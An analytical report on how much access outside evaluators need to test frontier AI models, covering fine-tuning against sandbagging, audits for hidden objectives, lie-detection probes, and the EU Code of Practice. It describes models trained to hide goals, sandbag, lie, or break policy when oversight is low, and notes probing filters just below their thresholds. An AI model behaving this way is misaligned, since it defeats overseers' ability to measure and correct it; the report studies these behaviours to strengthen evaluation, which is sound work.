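That mistake matters less to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is, since fine-tuning reveals the full ability whether or not the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this purpose, but caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that starts sandbagging on its own. The method also needs correct answers from the test itself, since models that sandbagged only on some tests did not improve after training on others. These answers are easy to get for multiple-choice questions, but the AI Security Institute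 doubts that the method would work for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect performance. It adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to fine-tune.

### Training data, test results and safeguard details

Charnock and colleagues divide the information a provider can share about its model into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. They combine these with model access to form three levels, AL1 to AL3. For training data, minimal disclosure includes a list of the topics the provider excluded. Substantial disclosure includes estimates of how much potentially dangerous material got past the filters and how common dangerous topics are in each language. An evaluator who learns that one language has far more of this material than the others could start testing in that language. Comprehensive disclosure lets the evaluator search the training data directly,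 under controls.

A provider may disclose anything from a yes-or-no statement about its internal tests to full transcripts. Intermediate levels of disclosure include details such as sample sizes and confidence intervals, which could show that a reassuring result rested on only a few runs. Full reports can reveal that the provider tested the model only with its safeguards on.

Safeguard details help evaluators decide what to attack. Many filters give each message a danger score and block it if the score passes a threshold. An evaluator who knows the threshold can check whether harmful requests that score just below it get through. With direct access to the filter, the evaluator can test it separately from the model.

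Documents also save time. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs code and settings that developers may have spent weeks or months refining. An evaluator with four weeks would struggle to recreate them, and poor settings could make a dangerous model look safe. An audit of the whole company requires still more information, in which Brundage and colleagues include records of how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power.

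Documents can leak too. A competitor could copy the provider's methods for choosing data, and an attacker could use the malicious prompts that the provider collected to train its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several providers might unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Training data proved decisive in a 2025 exercise at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it began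 to exploit the other five as well, which suggested that it had learned the general aim. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

| Team | Access | Found the hidden aim? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No | More than 70 |

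Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret, such as "this text is about reward models". Teams 1 and 2 used them to find the fictional documents. Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it seems, because the exercise shows more about the value of training data than about the value of weights. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. Its members used prefilling, a black-box technique in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer, to find suspicious terms, and then searched the training data. Marks and colleagues also found that searching the data by meaning could have replaced Team 1's use of a sparse autoencoder.

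It may also exaggerate the value of the data. Only one document in 10,000 was fictional, but those documents stated the secret outright. In a real model, an unwanted aim could come from many documents that never mention it. The comparison is also rough because there were only four teams, which differed in size and experience.

### Where white-box tools add little

Two larger studies in 2026 tested white-box tools without giving the investigator any training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if at least one was right.

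With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which were black-box and used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned it from example conversations. Steering towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

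The agent was part of the problem, since it sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. The difference between documents and conversations also suggests caution about all exercises with planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool that finds a planted behaviour may miss one that arose naturally.

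If a white-box tool uncovers a model's hidden rule, the evaluator might have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as breaking a safety policy only when oversight was low and logging was off. A third of the models explained their rule honestly, a third gave a false explanation, and a third had no training in explaining themselves. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict 90 more.

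When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and two other well-known methods did not reliably help. The models and rules were much simpler than those in a real evaluation, but Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that perform poorly in such an easy setting are unlikely to work in a harder one.

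They also prove that a white-box tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I measures how much the tool reveals about the model's next decision beyond what its earlier answers and explanations already show. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points (√0.01 = 0.1). If the answers and explanations already reveal everything, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. White-box tools can therefore add most when a model's explanations are misleading, but an evaluator often won't know in advance whether they are.

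Neither study let the investigator fine-tune the models, so their results don't weaken the case for fine-tuning access, which is currently stronger than the case for reading activations. An evaluator who can't get either kind of access may be able to ask for more data or computing power instead, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests can sometimes make up for limited access.

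## An experiment on how much access an audit needs

In their November 2026 preprint *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho varied an auditor's access, data and computing power together on three audit tasks and measured how well each combination worked. Deeper access made little difference to the first task and was essential for the second. On the third, more data could partly replace deeper access.

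### The procedure

In each task, a small neural network does the auditor's job. The researchers call it a probe, although unlike the probes described earlier it sometimes has to work from a model's outputs alone. The procedure has five main steps:

1. Choose an audit task and a score, such as how well the probe separates lies from honest replies.
2. Choose the resources to vary. Here they are the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which stands for the auditor's computing power. One combination, r, might be reply text only, 100 queries and a probe with 2,000 parameters (adjustable numbers).
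3. Train a probe with only the resources in r and score it on cases it hasn't seen.
4. Try other probe designs with the same resources and keep the best score, P(r).
5. Repeat this for every combination, then draw lines through the combinations that score equally, like contour lines on a map.

If an auditor with shallow access can use many queries to match the accuracy of one with deep access and few queries, then more queries can substitute for deeper access. If no number of queries is enough to match that accuracy, the auditor can't make this substitution.

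P(r) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because someone may find a better method that uses the same resources. This also makes the lines uncertain. If the researchers found a good method for one combination and a poor one for another, the second would look less useful than it is.

The contour plots also have a small bias in the other direction, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data and some runs scored well by chance. For one language model, the best run with reply text alone scored 0.81, while the average was 0.78. The lie-detection scores below are averages.

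### What AUROC measures

Two of the tasks use a score called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A lie detector gives every reply a number, which should be higher for lies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher number than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to give honest replies higher numbers than lies.

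Suppose three lies get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies get 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each lie with each honest reply gives six pairs. The lie has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC averages over all cutoffs, but an auditor has to pick one above which a reply counts as a lie. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, warn that this averaging can make comparisons between medical tests misleading, because one test may be better at strict cutoffs and the other at lenient ones.

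### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For a classifier that approves loans, this could be the difference between the approval rates for men and women. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding a gap in some and penalising it in others. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses.

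Data and computing power mattered more than access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs between groups. With four queries, an auditor can only see an approval rate of 0%, 50% or 100% for each group, and seeing the hidden layers did little to make up for such a small sample.

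The result depends on the developer reporting the classifier's real answers. In the second task, the developer sometimes returns the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. For each query, they picked a substitute input that was as similar as possible but got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell real responses from swapped ones.

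With outputs alone, AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. An answer of "approve" could belong to almost any input, so only someone who already knew the classifier well could tell that it was paired with the wrong one. Averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes, access to the logit (the raw score behind the prediction) added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. The average was then about 0.69, still far from reliable. Once the probe had access to some internals, more queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

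A cruder swap, which used the most similar input with the opposite prediction and didn't match the confidence, was much easier to catch. The logit alone was enough for near-perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on how carefully the developer cheats, which the auditor can't know in advance. In both versions, the hidden layers were genuine activations from the substitute input. A developer that could also forge activations would be harder to catch, although Goyal, Cen and Ho argue that many layers are harder to fake than one output.

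The classifiers in the first two tasks have fewer than 900 parameters each, while the language models in the third have 24 to 72 billion. The general pattern in the first two tasks is easy to explain and may well hold for larger systems, but the exact figures probably won't.

### Trading data for access

The third task was to detect lies by Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four language models whose weights anyone can download. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt contains an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply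 but not the system prompt.

The table gives the average AUROC for the four models with the largest probe. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

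Suppose an auditor has 100 transcripts and log-probabilities. The probe then scores 0.73, meaning it ranks 27% of pairs wrongly. The provider offers either 2,900 more transcripts or one hidden layer. The transcripts would raise the score to 0.90 (10% ranked wrongly) and the layer would raise it to 0.92 (8%), so the two offers are worth about the same. With both, the score would reach 0.98 (2%).

Hidden layers after the first add much less, about 0.01 or less each on average. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 at any level of access.

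On these averages, a provider that wanted to keep its hidden layers secret could offer more transcripts instead, at little cost to the audit. But the exchange rate varies a lot between models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Mistral, the extra transcripts improved the probe more than access to the hidden layer did. For Qwen, the probe misranked about 12% of pairs with the extra transcripts, compared with 2% with the hidden layer. An auditor who gave up the hidden layer for Qwen because doing so had worked for Mistral would have ended up with a much less accurate probe.

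The experiment probably understates what an auditor can do without access to hidden layers. The probe received the text only as compressed counts of word fragments and had no geographical facts to check it against. A person who read that Bishkek is a type of cuisine could look it up. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Liars' Bench study, a language model reading the transcripts was the best detector overall. Access to hidden layers matters more when the auditor can't check the answer, as when a model claims not to know something.

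The transcripts also need labels, and 3,000 transcripts without them would be much less useful. To label a reply as a lie, someone first has to establish what the model says when it has no reason to lie. The 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements per model, so the same number of transcripts on more varied statements might have helped more.

### Lies the probe has not seen

Goyal, Cen and Ho then tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In the first, a user who states a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model denies it. In the second, such a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a wrong option. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character, for example calling itself selfish when it normally claims to be supportive.

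With all six hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. The table shows the scores for each model. A dash means the benchmark has no suitable data.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Same, comparing only replies that deny knowledge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
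| Picks a wrong option | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

More access sometimes made the results worse. On wrong options, the probe for Llama scored 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and the probe for Mistral fell from 0.56 to 0.47. More access helped on denials of knowledge, where Mistral's score rose from 0.41 with text alone to 0.68, and Qwen's rose from 0.63 to 0.87. Extra transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new lies when the probe had access to hidden layers. The trade between data and access in the previous example therefore holds only for the kind of lie in the training data.

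A likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, since every lie in the training data followed one. Llama's score fell least on self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also include an instruction to lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found this kind of shortcut in eight probes from earlier research. One of their tests asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compares the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square ones, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should find the wrong answer more suspicious, but one that tracks obedience would prefer it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts mixed with answers that broke instructions. It was still a simple linear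 probe reading activations, so the improvement came from better training examples and not from deeper access.

The choice of training examples also mattered most in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 2,000 probes on a small open model from Google. The system prompts used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Across ten sets of deceptive replies, a standard probe averaged 0.69 and the best single alternative averaged 0.72. Picking the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.80, but this is an upper limit because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. An auditor who knows what kind of deception to look for may gain more from that knowledge than from access to another layer.

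A good AUROC may not be enough in practice. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on the same four models, using cutoffs that wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, a detector at that level would catch 47 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest replies. An auditor could use it to choose which transcripts to read, but not to show that a particular reply was a lie.

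### One access level for every audit

If a rule gave all auditors only a model's outputs, they could measure a fairness gap well enough but could not catch swapped answers. Giving them all full internals would expose the provider's secrets in a fairness audit for almost no benefit. Goyal, Cen and Ho recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. Brundage and colleagues also want access to depend on the audit, in proportion to the risk, with deeper access where the auditor has to provide more assurance.

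Even "one hidden layer" would be too vague for a contract, because the results depend on which layer the auditor gets. The layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit for familiar lies, while the layer nearest the input added some for swapped answers. For Llama's denials of knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues report that a standard probe scored 0.12 at one layer, far worse than guessing, but ranked the lies well at the middle layer. An auditor needs to be able to choose the layer or try several.

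Tailoring access to each audit gives providers more to argue about. A provider could offer transcripts in place of a hidden layer and claim that they work just as well for its model. The auditor couldn't check this, because comparing the two requires the access that the provider is withholding. The provider could run the experiment itself, so a rule could set a minimum level of access and allow a substitute only if the provider shows that it works equally well. The auditor would still need to see the data behind that claim, including whether it holds for unfamiliar kinds of lie.

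The experiment is also too narrow to set such a minimum for dangerous-capability tests. It compared only probes, so it provides no evidence about fine-tuning, which had the strongest evidence among the deeper methods, or about access to training data. It measured computing power by the size of the probe, but an evaluator testing for cyberattack skills needs computing power mainly to run the model many times. The probes only judged responses the models had already given, so the experiment did not test elicitation.

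## How the EU Code of Practice ties access to method

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires providers to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to conduct the evaluations that the rest of Appendix 3 describes, but the Code sets no minimum depth of access. Those evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art methods, so what counts as adequate access should change as the methods do. Appendix 3.5 requires providers to bring in independent external evaluators in most cases and to give them the same kinds of resources.

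### The four resources in Appendix 3.4

The first resource is access to the model. Samwald and colleagues list activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, and the model's written reasoning, all of which providers must grant "as appropriate". The list also includes the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". A provider without a helpful-only model doesn't have to build one under this clause and can offer the least restricted version it has.

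The list omits fine-tuning but doesn't rule it out, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set that other items may be added to. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune can cite Appendix 3.2, which gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation, and Appendix 3.3, which mentions fine-tuning attacks as a way to test safeguards.

The second resource is information: the model specification with its system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. A search for a hidden aim may require the training data, as it did in Anthropic's exercise with four teams, but a test of hacking skill usually doesn't. Evaluators also need to know how the provider's tests relate to its training. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it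 had built after training the model. A good score on one of those tests is stronger evidence because the model can't have been trained on it.

Evaluators must also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate in most cases, though Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement. A provider could probably justify ten days for repeating a familiar test on a slightly changed model, but would have more trouble doing so for a new method on a new model.

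The Code doesn't specify whether evaluators must have access to the model for the whole 20 days. Since that period covers design as well as testing, a provider could try to count days that evaluators spent preparing before they had access. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer access also has a drawback, because the model may change a great deal over four weeks and evaluators may end up testing a version too different from the released one.

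The last item covers compute, staff and engineering support. The compute budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Suppose a cyber evaluation has 200 tasks, the evaluator runs each one ten times, and each run uses 2 million tokens, for a total of 4 billion. If the provider caps usage at 200 million tokens a day, the runs take 20 days, and if a bug spoils them all, repeating them takes another 20. Engineering support is meant to catch such problems early, including refusals and software faults that make the model look less capable than it is. A provider may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that the evaluator has enough staff.

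### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk", which suggests that the duty applies to each risk separately. Every provider has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. On this reading, an evaluation by a firm that tests only hacking skills would not satisfy the provider's duty for biological weapons.

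The reporting clause is looser. If no outside evaluator took part, the provider must justify this to the AI Office. If one took part but tested only for cyberattacks, the provider must explain why it chose that evaluator, but does not have to explain why no outside evaluator tested the other risks.

The duty has two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The provider must know it well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

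- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

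Companies already reason in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The card describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5 and reports no new concerning alignment properties. To use the Code's exception, a provider would need more than an overall comparison, because a model can be weaker on average and still be better at one dangerous task.

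A weakness of the exception is that it relies on the kind of score an outside evaluator would check. A model that refuses or sandbags on the provider's benchmarks may score below the reference model and so avoid outside testing. The Code reduces this risk by requiring benchmarks that are at least state of the art and a wide safety margin. A reference model that was on sale before July 2025 may also never have had an outside evaluation. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

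The other exception is for a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

That allowance can change the outcome. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50 and the provider's own tests give 42. The provider normally adds 5 points for abilities its tests may have missed, so the total is 47 and the model passes. If the provider instead adds 10 points because no outsider has checked the result, the total is 52 and the model fails. The Code doesn't specify how much to add, so a provider could add very little.

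The exception also doesn't address cases where evaluators turn the work down because of poor terms. For example, every serious evaluator might decline an offer of three days of ordinary queries. The better reading is that this would not count as a failed search, since Appendix 3.5 also requires the provider to offer adequate access and time.

### Keeping test runs private

Providers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. Otherwise, a provider could train the model on the evaluator's questions, and the next round of testing would measure how well the model remembered them. The provider could also learn which abilities the evaluator was looking for and fix only those.

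If the provider keeps no logs because of the ban, it can't easily notice an evaluator misusing a helpful-only model, and its engineers can't diagnose a failed run unless the evaluator shows it to them. The provider's report to the AI Office must also include random samples from each relevant evaluation, so the contract should permit this.

The rules are different after release. Providers may store and analyse outside evaluators' results as part of market monitoring, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they need express permission to train on those results. Providers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. Appendix 3.5 doesn't repeat that promise for evaluators who test before release.

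### From the required method to adequate access

No single clause in the Code states that the method determines the access, but the conclusion follows from reading several together:

1. Outside evaluators conduct their evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3" (Appendix 3.5).
2. Those evaluations use at least state-of-the-art techniques to bring out the model's abilities and to counter sandbagging (Appendix 3.2).
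3. The provider gives evaluators adequate access to conduct them (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5).
4. If a state-of-the-art technique for the risk in question needs a certain kind of access, a provider that withholds this access has not given adequate access.

Fine-tuning is the clearest case, since it reliably brought out the hidden abilities in the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues. An evaluator who can't fine-tune has no comparable way to rule out sandbagging. A provider that doesn't allow fine-tuning would break its commitment on access and probably prevent the evaluator from meeting the standard for elicitation.

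The argument is even stronger if customers can fine-tune the model, because elicitation has to at least match what the relevant misuse actors could do, and some of those actors may be customers. A provider that sells fine-tuning to the public therefore has little basis for denying it to an evaluator.

The phrase "as appropriate" weakens the argument only somewhat, because "appropriate" in the Code means suitable and necessary. A provider therefore can't refuse access to gradients just because granting it would be inconvenient or delay a release. It can refuse if the access isn't necessary, for example if another technique works equally well. White-box tools often added little in the two 2026 studies that tested them, so a provider can more easily defend refusing to share activations than refusing to allow fine-tuning.

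Security is a more serious limit. When deciding how much deep access is adequate, providers must take into account the risks to the model's security and protect the evaluations with appropriate security measures. This could mean that a high enough risk makes less access adequate, or that the risk only affects how the provider grants access, for example on its own premises instead of over the internet. The duty to add security measures supports the second reading, because they would be less necessary if the provider could refuse access. But the wording allows both readings, and the first could be supported by the fact that a stolen model is itself a systemic risk.

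Appendix 3.5 also makes the duty to provide access subject to one security rule, on background checks for people who might be able to read or change an unreleased model's weights. This rule could delay an evaluation, but it doesn't give providers a general right to refuse access. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, and a provider using that exemption could hardly cite theft as a reason to restrict evaluators.

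A provider could also offer to do the fine-tuning itself, using examples from the evaluator. This would protect the weights and might satisfy the Code if the evaluator could check the work and repeat it with other settings. The provider would see the examples, so the evaluator would have to agree to the arrangement.

The provider makes all these decisions first, and the Code gives evaluators no way to appeal. But the provider's report to the AI Office must describe the access and resources that its own teams and the outside evaluators had. The provider can also have the evaluators send their part of the report directly to the Office. If the report shows that the internal team fine-tuned the model while the outside evaluators could only send queries, the provider will struggle to claim that fine-tuning was unnecessary.

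### Do the three access levels fit the Code?

Charnock and colleagues try to make "adequate access" more concrete by matching their access levels, AL1 to AL3, to the Code's three standards. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, written reasoning, classifiers on or off | System prompt, training topics, statements about internal results, details of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
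| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits, custom loss functions, direct access to classifiers | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

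They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the evaluation or where privacy tools make white-box access safe. They base AL1 partly on the Code's rules for market monitoring, which require providers to give some outsiders access, after release, to the least restricted version of the model and its written reasoning. They argue that evaluators should get the same access before release because the security risks are similar.

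For AL2, they rely on precedents. OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning on custom data and access to log-probabilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards work. They place white-box access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

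This last step doesn't fit the Code's text well. Appendix 3.4 lists activations and gradients among the access providers must grant where appropriate. If they always went beyond the state of the art, the Code would seldom require them, and listing them would serve little purpose. Appendix 3.5 uses the same list for outside evaluators and removes nothing from it, which makes it harder to argue that these items are there only for internal teams, who already have the weights.

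Precedents are also doubtful evidence of the state of the art. What a few companies have allowed is evidence of best practice. But research on open models can make a technique state of the art before any company lets outsiders use it on a closed one. On that view, fine-tuning is state of the art because experiments support it, and would be even if OpenAI had never offered it. Some white-box techniques might also qualify, although the evidence for them is weaker.

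Another problem with the case for AL1 as the minimum is that the Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. An evaluator with only black-box access can meet that standard for some tests, but not for those where fine-tuning is the best technique. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. They also expect to revise the levels as practice changes, and note that they had only public information about the access evaluators receive.

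The information in the table doesn't match the Code exactly either. Appendix 3.4 mentions "relevant training data", but AL1 and AL2 include only descriptions of the data, such as its topics. If a test needs the data itself, an evaluator with AL2 access would have less than the Code requires.

The levels are still useful in a contract, because "AL2" is much more specific than "adequate access". For a model with significant new abilities, AL2 is a more plausible starting point than AL1, and Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible for today's providers. The parties could then add activations or training data for the tests that need them.

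### Objections during the drafting

Industry objected to the demands on providers while the experts were still drafting the Code. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the technology sector remained concerned about the third draft. Microsoft set out its objections to outside evaluation in two papers. The entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2025) shows that the company's German subsidiary sent comments to the economics ministry in February and April 2025.

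In the earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to a duty to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support, compute and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies gave selected assessors access on strict terms. It wanted the Code to recognise other approaches after release, such as independent research and bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws.

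The later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that outside testing should be voluntary. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but recital 114 lets them choose internal or external testing. Microsoft added that the science was young, qualified assessors were few, and there was no agreed way to judge whether an external test was valid. It concluded that a mandate would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft also asked for less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access.

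Microsoft proposed that the Code encourage outside testing before release only if three conditions are met: the model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and it can find a qualified assessor. The final Code's two exceptions correspond to the conditions about additional risk and finding an assessor, but it has no exception for providers with enough expertise of their own. Such an exception would have excused the largest companies, and expertise doesn't remove the conflict of interest that outside evaluators are meant to address.

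The legal objection is strong as a reading of the AI Act, but the Code is voluntary, and Microsoft itself signed it. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that rejects outside testing can decline to sign and show compliance in another way, but it would give up the reduced paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission promises signatories.

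The objection about norms conflicts with the purpose of the state-of-the-art clause, which is to keep a few providers from setting their own standard. Microsoft's alternatives would also come too late for a release decision. The Code includes bug bounties and outside research, but as examples of monitoring after release.

Microsoft's practical concerns are harder to dismiss. Qualified evaluators are still scarce, and supervising them takes staff away from other safety work. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can adopt safeguards that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, secure reading rooms and a liaison who coordinates the evaluation. Shared standards would also save time negotiating each contract. They concede that setting up these safeguards takes experienced staff whom a company may not have.

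### The access evaluators actually get

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published indicators of how eight companies handled outside testing, based on company documents and a survey. The table shows the five companies that reported some outside testing. The figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are the longest time any evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had less. The figure for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues and refers to Apollo Research and UK AISI.

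| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version through an online interface | A week or less |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base version, without filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries with safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base version, without filters | More than 5 weeks |
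| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base version, without filters | Not reported |

No company in the table reported access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning. Anthropic and OpenAI gave less time than the Code's example of 20 working days, while Google DeepMind's range includes it. These figures don't prove that anyone broke the Code, because the 20 days are only an example and some of the tests predate the final text. The institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Those three companies and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

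Companies that gave evaluators longer access didn't always disclose more about methods. xAI reported the longest access but didn't name its evaluators, and a separate Future of Life Institute comparison found no mention of xAI's elicitation methods. OpenAI reported using helpful-only versions and scaffolds in its own evaluations, but its GPT-5 system card didn't specify which ones. Without that information, readers can't tell whether outside evaluators had the access they needed to repeat OpenAI's tests.

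Practice was closer to the Code on the privacy of test runs. Anthropic used settings that stored no content, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they did not log or keep evaluators' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered the same where technically feasible, but evaluators had to request it. Under the Code, privacy is the default, and the provider has to ask before storing anything.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described access more than a few weeks before launch as rare. A case from April shows that the timing of access can matter as much as its length. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with those safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration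 worked. OpenAI relied on its own external red-teaming campaigns, which it said confirmed the fix.

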